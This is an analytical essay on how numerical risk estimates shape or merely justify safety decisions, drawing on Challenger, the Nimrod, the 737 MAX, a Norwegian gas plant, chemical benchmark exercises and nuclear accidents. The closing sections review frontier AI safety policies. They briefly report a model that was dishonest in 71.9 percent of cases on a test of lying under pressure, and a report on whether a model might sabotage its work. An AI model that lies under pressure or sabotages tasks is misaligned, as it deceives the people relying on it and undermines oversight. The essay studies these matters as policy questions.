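The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. He found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one.

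The managers' number was made to fit a desired result. In one document, NASA argued that the chance of success had to be very close to 1 because the shuttle carried people, which treats a requirement as evidence. Feynman also examined an estimate for the main engines and concluded that NASA had chosen a failure probability for each part so that the total would come to 1 in 100,000.

NASA also ignored numbers it did not like. In the early 1980s, a study for the US Air Force used the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets to estimate that a booster would fail about once in 35 launches. NASA's managers kept their own figure of 1 in 100,000. The shuttle's flight record was still too short to test these figures, because even at the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk, there was a 79 percent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. Challenger was lost on the 25th. The probability of at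 least one loss in 25 flights was 22 percent on the engineers' figure and 1 in 4,000 on the managers'.

Neither figure appears to have settled the decision to launch. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working, but they did not give a probability. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used data from earlier flights to estimate at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic seal failure at the launch temperature of 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. An estimate like that would have given managers a clear reason to wait for a warmer day, though they might have ignored it too.

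### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 on the safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared in the years before the accident.

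Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. Engineers had added in-flight refuelling only in the 1980s, so the early years of that record were no evidence that refuelling was safe. BAE Systems presented its work as complete, and the ministry's team accepted it, although 40 percent of the hazards were still "open" and 30 percent were "unclassified", including the fire hazard around the duct.

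Here the belief that the aircraft was safe shaped the conclusion, and nobody properly estimated the most important risk. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. Rae and colleagues add that he criticised writing reports that record only what the analysts did and giving the conclusions elsewhere, such as in a slide presentation. A reader then cannot check whether the conclusions follow from the analysis.

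### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. In an analysis dated 3 December, FAA staff estimated that without a change to the software, about 15 more fatal crashes would occur over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

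The FAA accepted that the software needed changing, but used the estimate to justify keeping the aircraft flying until then, relying on pilots to handle the problem. The estimate came almost four weeks after the November order, so it cannot have prompted that order. It could only have counted for or against the decision to keep the aircraft flying.

An estimate of 15 crashes could seem compatible with waiting for a repair because, as at Davis-Besse, a risk that is unacceptable over the long term looks much smaller over a few months. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, the estimate works out to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft were flying, so the chance of another crash during a ten-month wait would be 3 percent.

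But at one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, the crash that had just happened was unlikely. Airlines had operated fewer than 250 of the aircraft for 17 months before it, or less than 355 aircraft-years, so the chance of even one crash in that time was less than 4 percent. The FAA's staff had also reportedly assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly, and one crew had already failed. A single accident is weak evidence of a rate, but it was a reason to doubt the estimate before relying on it to keep the aircraft in service.

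### Tests for telling justification from influence

Investigators can rarely observe what people would have decided without a number. They can look for signs that the decision came before the number, though each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Question | Sign of justification | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the analysis come before the commitment? | Managers had already signed contracts or announced the choice | A rougher estimate had already guided them |
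| Did analysts compare real alternatives? | They examined only the chosen option | The law allowed only one option |
| Which way did revisions move the estimate? | Always towards approval | The first estimate was deliberately pessimistic |
| How did the result come to meet the limit? | Analysts changed their assumptions | Engineers changed the design |
| Could a bad result have changed the decision? | Nobody can say what result would have done so | The choice was clearly safe under any plausible estimate |

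Checking for bias in the revisions requires the drafts as well as the final report. If errors were equally likely in both directions, six independent corrections would all favour approval only one time in 64. A result just inside the limit may mean that someone adjusted the numbers, or that a careful designer added safety equipment until the plant passed. An investigator can distinguish the two by checking whether the plant changed between drafts or only the spreadsheet did.

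A Norwegian plant that liquefies and stores natural gas is a good case for these tests because they support different conclusions about it. The energy company Lyse and its partner Skangass built the plant at Risavika, near Stavanger, a few hundred metres from a ferry terminal. Lyse paid for a review of the plant's risk analyses, *Risiko og beslutningsprosesser i forbindelse med LNG-anlegget i Risavika i Sola kommune* (Vatn, 2009). The review did not verify the analyses or investigate events before April 2008.

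The timing suggests that the risk analysis served to justify a decision already made. Norway's civil protection directorate granted the permit in December 2007 based on an early analysis of a generic design. Analysts did not finish assessing the plant the companies meant to build until August 2008. The permit required an updated analysis with acceptable results before the plant could start operating, but by then the companies would have built it, and refusing permission would have been far more expensive than changing the location during planning.

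The alternatives were also limited, because the ferry terminal's position was already fixed by the time of the second analysis, even though the terminal was the main reason for the risk of an accident with many deaths. People who took part in discussions about the plant blamed poor coordination and unclear responsibility. Lindøe and Kringen (2015), who also studied the site, warn more generally in *Risk governance of hazardous industrial ports and areas* that each company in an industrial area may follow the rules while nobody properly evaluates the combined risk.

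The revisions and the result do not suggest that anyone adjusted the numbers to pass. Between the two analyses, Lyse made its limit for neighbours ten times stricter, from a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. This probably made little difference, because the estimated risk to nearby residents was far below both limits. The risk of an accident with many deaths was around the middle of the band in which Lyse had to look for improvements, well below the upper limit. However, Lyse had chosen the limits itself, following British practice. The same result would have exceeded the much stricter guideline values used in the Netherlands.

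The second analysis did lead to changes at the plant. It had assumed that operators would take ten minutes to stop a leak while a ship or lorry was loading. Lyse decided to install an automatic system that would stop the pumps within 15 to 30 seconds of detecting gas. Vatn expected this system, together with cameras that can detect a gas cloud, remote-controlled fire pumps and more fire protection, to halve the risk of a major accident.

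The numbers therefore appear to have influenced the equipment but not the decision to build next to a ferry terminal. Vinnem, who had already criticised the plant's approval, concludes in *Risk analysis and risk acceptance criteria in the planning processes* (2010) that this kind of regulation works only if the developer uses it conscientiously and with an open mind. Otherwise, the authorities may be unable to correct the situation. Vinnem thinks it would be more robust for authorities to define tolerable risk themselves, as in some other countries. That would have prevented Lyse from choosing its own limits, but an authority could still have issued the permit too early.

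### Whether having to give numbers still constrains a choice

Defenders of quantification can accept that people often decide before they calculate. They reply that having to justify a decision in numbers still rules out some choices, because no plausible assumptions will support them, and leaves a record that others can challenge.

Harrington and colleagues think agencies analyse a single option partly because officials would find it awkward to reject another with higher net benefits. This is some evidence that such comparisons can constrain officials, who would otherwise have no reason to avoid them. But officials can easily escape the constraint by not asking for estimates of other options.

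Officials have described analyses as more useful than the critics suggest. In an earlier survey of 20 analyses that Williams cites, they said that ten had helped to identify the most cost-effective approach, while only two had served to defend or document a decision and one had played no role. Officials have an obvious motive to give such answers, but economists working under laws in which Congress required economic analysis also told Williams that they had about as much influence as they thought they should.

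The presidential orders that require analysis are weaker because nobody can enforce them in court. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie report in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* that agency officials interviewed in 2019 expected judges to pay closer attention to economic analysis after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on power station emissions. Closer attention would give opponents more chance to attack a bad estimate, and agencies more reason to write the kind of defensive document that Wagner criticised.

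White House reviewers can challenge an analysis before it reaches a court. Ellig and Fike cite a 2003 government audit that found many cases in which reviewers had changed an agency's analysis or its explanation of how the analysis related to the rule. But reviewers answer to the president, and according to Williams, the White House told some of them to back off when they objected to the FDA's seafood estimates.

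The seafood analysis still contained Williams's higher cost estimate, and the promise to prevent half of all seafood illnesses was specific enough to check. Williams says the reduction did not happen, but the rule was already in force. Similarly, a congressional committee published the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes and asked why the aircraft had kept flying, but only after the second crash. A written number makes it easier to hold people to account afterwards, but it can prevent harm only if someone with the power to stop the decision sees it in time and is willing to act on it.

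Numbers can also make a poor decision harder to challenge. Ellig and Fike describe a concern about "false formality", in which an agency presents many quantified costs and benefits but ignores important unquantified ones. An outsider may need a specialist and months of work to find the omission. A company making a reverse ALARP argument has a similar advantage, because a worker who objects to losing a precaution may have no way to check the company's calculation.

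Harrington and colleagues propose that agencies prepare a preliminary analysis at least six months before the final internal review, with rough costs and benefits for every serious option. Ellig and Fike's study of 71 proposed rules gives some support for starting earlier, since agencies that asked the public for comments before proposing a rule tended to produce better analyses. But agencies that held public meetings with interested parties at that stage tended to produce worse ones, perhaps because they relied on what the parties had agreed. The study scored the agencies' documents, so it cannot show whether earlier analysis led to better rules.

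## How false precision enters a decision

Even an analyst who isn't trying to justify a decision can mislead a decision-maker through false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. One analysis of a plant that used sulphur dioxide put the frequency of a certain hose leak at 5.569 × 10⁻⁷ a year. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment in Central and Eastern European Countries* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) reports that safety specialists who reviewed the analysis gave figures for the same leak ranging from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. The original analysis gave the frequency to four significant figures when even its order of magnitude was uncertain.

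### Several teams, one ammonia store

The best evidence on how far such figures can be trusted comes from exercises in which several teams assess the same plant. Eleven teams in a European exercise between 1988 and 1990 produced greatly differing results, but according to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), nobody could trace the reasons in enough detail.

A second exercise, from 1998 to 2001, aimed to find those reasons. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe how seven teams, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO, analysed an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and questioned the staff. Each then used its own methods to assess eleven specified accidents. Six teams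 estimated frequencies, and the seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would need.

In the first round, the highest estimated frequency was more than 1,000 times the lowest for four of the eleven accidents. Part of this spread came from how the exercise was set up. For one pipe, the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres, and a pipe 100 times longer has about 100 times as many places to break. Only some teams had allowed for the hours when equipment stood idle. The organisers therefore fixed the lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams calculated again.

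| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Burst truck tank | 150 | 3,100 |
| Burst pressurised storage tank | 26 | 33 |

Across all eleven accidents, the median ratio fell from about 150 to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the differences shrank to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck unloading arm. But in their results, estimates for the ship unloading arm still differed by a factor of 615, and the spread for the truck tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

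Most of the remaining spread came from judgement. Teams used different databases of past failures, or chose different figures from the same database, and disagreed about which causes to include. For the truck unloading arm, one team considered a mechanical break, a truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected one. It had data only for the first cause and guessed the other three. Those guesses made up most of its total, which was 350 times the next highest estimate. The other five teams' estimates differed by a factor of 40, but their closer agreement does not prove them right, since teams can share a database or overlook the same cause.

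The teams agreed much more closely on which accident was most likely than on how often it would happen. When they used common assumptions, all six ranked the ship unloading arm first, even though their estimates ranged from one failure in 125 years to one in 77,000 years. This agreement supports Apostolakis's defence of risk models, which relies on their rankings rather than their totals.

Planners need more than a ranking, and different teams would have given them different advice. One team calculated that a burst storage tank would produce a concentration lethal to one person in 100 at a distance of 570 metres, while another calculated 3,800 metres. The teams' final risk maps differed less. The average distance from the plant to the line where a resident's yearly risk of death falls to 10⁻⁶ ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. Using the larger distance would mean restricting about four times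 as much land. However, the disagreement did not affect the verdict on the risk of an accident with many deaths. The organisers had invented a dense population around the site, and every team that calculated this risk found it far above the Dutch limit.

### Corrections to a single analysis

The sulphur dioxide plant was from a third exercise with a different design. Officials and risk specialists from new and candidate EU member states reviewed one existing analysis and replaced the inputs they disagreed with. They disagreed most about a collision that would release 54 tonnes of sulphur dioxide while workers were changing a rail wagon.

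In the original analysis, this collision required three mistakes. Somebody had to leave a track barrier open (probability 0.03), the crew had to leave the old wagon in place (0.00003), and the driver had to exceed the speed limit (0.00001). Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by ten wagon changes a year, gives 9 × 10⁻¹¹ collisions a year, or one in 11 billion years.

The reviewers' figures for the collision ranged from 10⁻¹¹ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, a factor of five million. Their estimates for each input varied less, by factors of 30,000 for leaving the old wagon in place, 30 for the barrier and 50 for the speed limit. When analysts multiply probabilities, they also multiply the errors, and they assume that the mistakes are independent, although a crew in a hurry might make all three.

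The consultant who supplied the plant's original frequencies said that some of the reviewers' values were unrealistic and that existing data would probably not support them. The reviewers, in turn, found three of the seven original figures for human error unrealistic, including the one for speeding, which they typically put about 100 times higher. Neither side could show which figures were right, because the frequency of such errors depends on the instructions and habits of a particular workforce.

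The original analysis assumed that workers would take 20 to 30 minutes to stop a leak from a flange, and few reviewers questioned this. When the organisers tried 40, 60 and 120 minutes, the calculated risk rose substantially. Debating the frequencies had distracted the reviewers from this assumption, which mattered more for that accident.

Rae and colleagues, who cite these exercises against the claim that risk estimates are accurate, say that differences of more than three orders of magnitude were common and that some reached six. The rail collision fits the upper figure, but the reviewers in that exercise were adjusting someone else's analysis. The ammonia exercise supports a more modest claim, because once the teams shared the basic facts about the plant, their estimates still differed by more than three orders of magnitude for only two of the eleven accidents.

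### An estimate just below the limit

Suppose a company plans a plant in the Netherlands, where the limit for a new installation is a yearly risk of death of 10⁻⁶ for someone living nearby. Its analysts estimate 8 × 10⁻⁷, and they report that the plant passes. The probability that the true risk is above the limit depends on how wrong the estimate could be.

Suppose the error is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the true risk follows a bell curve. This is a natural choice when many uncertain factors multiply. Suppose also that the median is 8 × 10⁻⁷ and the 95th percentile is ten times higher, at 8 × 10⁻⁶.

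1. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Here that distance is ln 10, or 2.303, so one standard deviation is 2.303 ÷ 1.645 = 1.40.
2. The limit is 1.25 times the estimate, and ln 1.25 is 0.223.
3. The limit therefore lies 0.223 ÷ 1.40 = 0.16 standard deviations above the median.
4. About 44 percent of a bell curve lies above that point.

So the plant that passed still has a 44 percent chance of exceeding the limit. The evidence supports precision only to about the nearest power of ten, and rounding the estimate that way would give 10⁻⁶, which is exactly the limit.

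The next table shows how the answer changes with the uncertainty and with the distance from the limit.

| 95th percentile ÷ median | Chance of exceeding the limit, estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Chance of exceeding the limit, estimate of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 44% | 5% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% |

When a plant's estimated risk is close to the limit, even a fairly good estimate is little better than a coin toss for judging whether the true risk is below it. A plant whose estimate is a tenth of the limit is safe to approve if the uncertainty is moderate, but not if the uncertainty is as large as some of the differences between the ammonia teams' estimates.

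The result also depends on which average the analysts report. With this much uncertainty, the mean of the distribution is 2.7 times the median, because a few very high possible values raise it. If the median is 8 × 10⁻⁷, the mean is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the plant exceeds a limit that applies to the mean. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 compares mean values with its limits for this kind of reason. If the mean were 8 × 10⁻⁷ instead, the chance of exceeding the limit would fall to about 20 percent.

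If a company argues that the true risk is probably well below the estimate because its analysts made pessimistic assumptions throughout, the analysts should say how far below and why. Many analysts give no range at all, as at Davis-Besse, and Pasman and Rogers call the presentation of ranges "still uncommon". Stated ranges can mislead too. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on equipment reliability in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

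### Predicted and observed core damage

Reactors provide a rare chance to compare risk estimates with experience, because the world's nuclear power plants have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years. In the 1990s, American owners mostly estimated core damage frequencies between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. If 5 × 10⁻⁵ were right for every reactor in the world, the expected number of core damage accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be one. The table gives the chance of at least as many accidents as actually happened, assuming accidents are independent.

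| Accidents counted | Number | Chance if one was expected |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 | 26% |
| The same, with Chernobyl | 3 | 8% |
| The same, with each of Fukushima's three melted cores counted separately | 5 | 0.4% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima once, and smaller fuel melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 6 | 0.06% |

The record is either unremarkable or almost impossible to reconcile with the prediction, depending on what counts as an accident. All three Fukushima meltdowns belong in a count of how often cores melt. But one tsunami disabled all three reactors, so the meltdowns were not independent, and 0.4 percent exaggerates the evidence against the prediction. The smaller accidents are also hard to classify because, although fuel melted in each, Fermi 1 was an experimental breeder reactor and the French reactors were gas-cooled.

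People also disagree about which reactors belong in the comparison. Defenders of the estimates exclude Chernobyl because no Western regulator would have licensed its design. They add that owners improved their plants after each accident, so a model of a modern plant does not describe the plants of 1979. The United States has had one such accident at a commercial light-water reactor in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one over that period was 22 percent.

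In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), the physicist Suvrat Raju concluded that the record rules out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions. If the accident rate were 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 0.1 percent, but at 10⁻⁴ it would be 32 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the most optimistic estimates for the whole fleet, but weak evidence about estimates near 10⁻⁴.

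Plant owners and the NRC calculate very different risks for the same event. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) compares their estimates for ten serious violations since 2000. The owners' estimates averaged 12.7 percent of the NRC's, and the closest was half. However, Lochbaum wrote this blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, and picked violations that the NRC had rated as serious, which favours cases where the NRC's estimate was high.

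The gap between the industry's figures and the NRC's has narrowed from roughly fiftyfold in the 1970s to eightfold, which is still enough to decide whether a plant passes. Lochbaum argues that the gap has barely narrowed, because the industry's figures for the ten most significant events of the 1970s averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's. But that average includes the Three Mile Island accident, which both sides put at 100 percent because the core had already melted. For the other nine events, the average was about 2 percent.

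### How readers respond to exact figures and ranges

False precision is more harmful because readers often take it as a sign of knowledge instead of discounting it. In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer found that people saw advisers who gave precise estimates as more confident than those who gave round ones, and were more willing to take advice from the precise advisers. Precise figures are also stronger anchors. Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy (2008) showed that people adjust less from a precise starting price than from a round one.

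Very precise numbers may sway experts less than amateurs. David Loschelder and colleagues (2016) tested 1,320 experts and amateurs in negotiations over property, jewellery, cars and jobs. Amateurs moved closer to an opening offer as it became more precise. Experts did so only up to a point, after which they took extra precision as a sign of incompetence unless the other side gave reasons for it. A reactor engineer might likewise distrust an estimate of 5.569 × 10⁻⁷, whereas a minister or company director might not. No experiment appears to have tested this with a safety case.

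Analysts sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people, using facts about subjects such as migration and global warming. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of as a numerical range.

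This suggests that a safety analyst would lose little by printing a range. But official statistics usually have much narrower ranges than accident frequencies, and a reader may think differently about an expert who can't say whether an accident will happen once in 1,000 years or once in 100,000. In earlier experiments with simulated news stories, Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic (1995) found that some people took a range of risk estimates as a sign of honesty, and others as a sign of incompetence. Participants also found very low estimates, such as one in a million, less credible than higher ones.

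### Leaving the number out

A regulator worried about false precision can also stop publishing a figure. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. In its economic analysis for a rule on emissions from new gas turbines, the agency wrote that its earlier figures had given the public false precision and more confidence than the science could support. It said it would keep estimating the tonnes of pollution avoided, and would return to money values once it had enough confidence in the modelling.

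Concern about false precision is reasonable. To value cleaner air, analysts have to estimate how emissions change the air people breathe, how that air affects their health, and what a prevented death is worth, and an error at any step carries through to the total. But uncertainty is also a reason to publish a range, and the costs of a rule are uncertain too. The NRC's station blackout rule cost almost four times the agency's forecast, and this error did not lead anyone to conclude that agencies should stop estimating costs.

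Critics of the EPA's decision replied that people tend to treat an omitted number as zero. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and has health benefits between $50 million and $800 million. If the agency prints only the cost, the summary's only figure is a $100 million loss, which is outside the plausible range of a $50 million loss to a $700 million gain. The EPA answered that declining to put a price on health effects does not mean ignoring them. A careful official can still weigh unpriced effects, but the NRC's later judgment that the unquantified benefits of its aircraft impact rule were not worth the cost suggests that agencies do not keep doing so for long.

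A federal appeals court rejected a similar omission in 2007, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA*. The US traffic safety agency had set fuel economy standards for light trucks without giving any value to lower carbon emissions, arguing that the value was too uncertain. The court replied that estimates varied, but that the value was certainly not zero.

An agency can avoid both false precision and a false zero by calculating a break-even point, as White House guidance recommended in 2003. At $10 million for each death prevented, the $100 million rule would have to prevent ten deaths a year to justify its cost. Officials can then ask whether ten is plausible, which is much easier than agreeing on a best estimate.

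### What words conceal

Replacing a doubtful number with a word such as "low" removes the false precision but can hide more than a rough number would. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 report had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

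Publishing definitions of probability phrases does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability below 10 percent and "very likely" for one above 90 percent. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested readers in 24 countries and found that they interpreted such phrases as much closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase.

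Risk analysts have the same difficulty. In the ammonia exercise, teams meant different things by "likely event" and "catastrophic event". The team that counted failures classed the breakdown of the ship unloading arm as "highly improbable" because more than three things would have to go wrong, but it didn't account for how easily each could happen. The six teams that estimated frequencies all eventually ranked the breakdown as the most frequent accident.

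The rail collision is a more extreme example. The reviewers all accepted the plant operator's rating for it, the lowest of four, which meant that it should not happen during the plant's life. When they then estimated its frequency, their numbers differed by a factor of five million.

The verbal rating is defensible if the only question is whether to expect the accident, because it was compatible with every reviewer's frequency and nobody had evidence for anything more exact. But it is too vague for deciding what prevention is worth. If the release would kill 500 people and Britain's figure of £2 million applies to each death prevented, eliminating the risk is worth £50,000 a year at the highest frequency and a penny a year at the lowest. The rating covers both, so a manager could use it to defend either buying a stronger barrier or doing nothing.

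## What the record implies for frontier AI safety policies

Companies that build the most advanced AI models make most of their safety decisions with verbal categories, much like the rail operator's rating. Each large developer publishes a frontier AI safety policy, which sets rules for testing its models and acting on the results. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that trigger safeguards or a halt once a model has them, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold would instead set a maximum probability for a given harm, as the NRC's limits do for core damage.

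### How four developers decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that all developers of such systems make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it gives no figure for "significantly more likely". Anthropic says it expects to meet this standard itself but cannot guarantee it.

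Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a log of policy changes that these reports "quantify risk", but the policy does not require a probability. The policy does use numbers in its threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Both figures describe what AI can do rather than how much harm it might cause.

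OpenAI wrote its public *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework has three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The top cyber tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has set no such tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and calls its approach to that risk exploratory. Before a release, OpenAI runs tests with warning scores chosen in advance, then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its rules for accepting a risk specify a size of harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, but not the maximum probability that a complete risk threshold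 would also need.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm in a given way. Google treats a model below every level as acceptable. If a model reaches a level for misuse, the company considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and whether competitors already offer similar abilities with few safeguards. An unacceptable model could therefore become acceptable because a competitor released a similarly capable one with few safeguards. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

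Of the four, xAI came closest to a numerical rule for release. In December 2025, xAI (2025) listed two "risk acceptance criteria". The first was that a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The second was that it was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. In a new policy dated 30 June, xAI (2026) dropped both cut-offs. The company now says it estimates the probability and severity of harm and applies acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but it gives no figure for the criteria or the margin.

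### What a test score leaves out

xAI's cut-offs resembled a nuclear regulator's limits, but they applied to test scores. Suppose a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions, and a user rephrases the same question 20 times. If the attempts were independent, the user would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. To estimate the harm, an analyst would also need to know how many people would try, how much an answer would help them, and how likely they would be to complete the remaining steps of an attack. The harm could grow while the score stayed the same, simply because more dangerous people started using the model.

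A test score has an advantage over an estimate of harm because anyone with the test can check it, but the test has to measure something relevant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

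Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have a rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including risks from cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They may give these estimates in words, so a company can report that a harm is "unlikely" and its impact "high".

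Signatories must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They normally do this with measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. They must then apply the tiers with a safety margin and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

The Code therefore lets OpenAI and xAI say that they estimate probability and severity without publishing a figure. OpenAI's public text is a summary, so regulators may see more detail than the public does. But xAI removed its two cut-offs in the same version of its policy that adopted much of the Code's wording, so outsiders have less to check than before.

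### Recorded decisions

Four decisions from 2025 and 2026 are public enough to examine. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. Later that year, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. According to the LessWrong post, the model was dishonest in 71.9 percent of MASK cases, far above xAI's limit of 50 percent, and xAI gave reasons for releasing it anyway. In the other three decisions, the developer had no numerical limit that gave a clear answer.

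In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised not to rely on those assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

The most consequential decision concerned Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff concluded on 6 August, after several days of internal tests, that they could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability. The company had already defined that level in its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The next day, OpenAI announced tighter security and a pause in any internal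 work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The timing suggests that the tests caused the pause, although alarmed security staff might have demanded one without a formal threshold.

None of these decisions depended on an estimate of the probability of harm, and no other published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. On the public record, companies have changed what they did because of verbal judgements about capability but not because of risk estimates, though they may have used such estimates privately.

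### The proposal to derive capability thresholds from risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, it could require that an AI system not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Analysts would then model how a system could lead to that damage, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities would become the capability thresholds, and staff would test each new model against them.

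Under this plan, analysts would do the most uncertain calculation while the company was writing its policy, when they have less reason to aim for a particular answer than just before a launch. Koessler and colleagues also expect risk thresholds to help companies divide safety spending consistently between dangers, and to make it harder to adjust what counts as acceptable risk after seeing the result.

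Koessler and colleagues do not want risk thresholds to decide releases automatically. AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and a company facing a limit would have an incentive to produce low estimates. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how to weigh the harms of a general-purpose technology against its benefits. Until estimates improve, they think companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds.

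The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, prefers capability thresholds because it finds capabilities easier to measure than risk. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that aviation regulators can limit failures per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little history to draw on, and their systems may fail in new ways. The Forum concedes that capabilities are an indirect proxy for risk and may not reflect how people use a model after its release.

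Both groups think companies should base today's decisions mostly on capabilities, but they disagree about whether companies should already state the level of risk those capabilities pose. Apostolakis's argument about safety engineers applies here, because a developer that picks a capability threshold has already made a judgement about probability, whether or not it writes the number down.

### Estimates of cyber and biological risk

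The most detailed attempt to supply such numbers comes from the research group SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In one of them, organised criminals break into small and medium-sized companies, encrypt their data and demand a ransom. Without AI, the expected damage is:

10 criminal groups × 200 attacks each per year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million per success = $102 million a year

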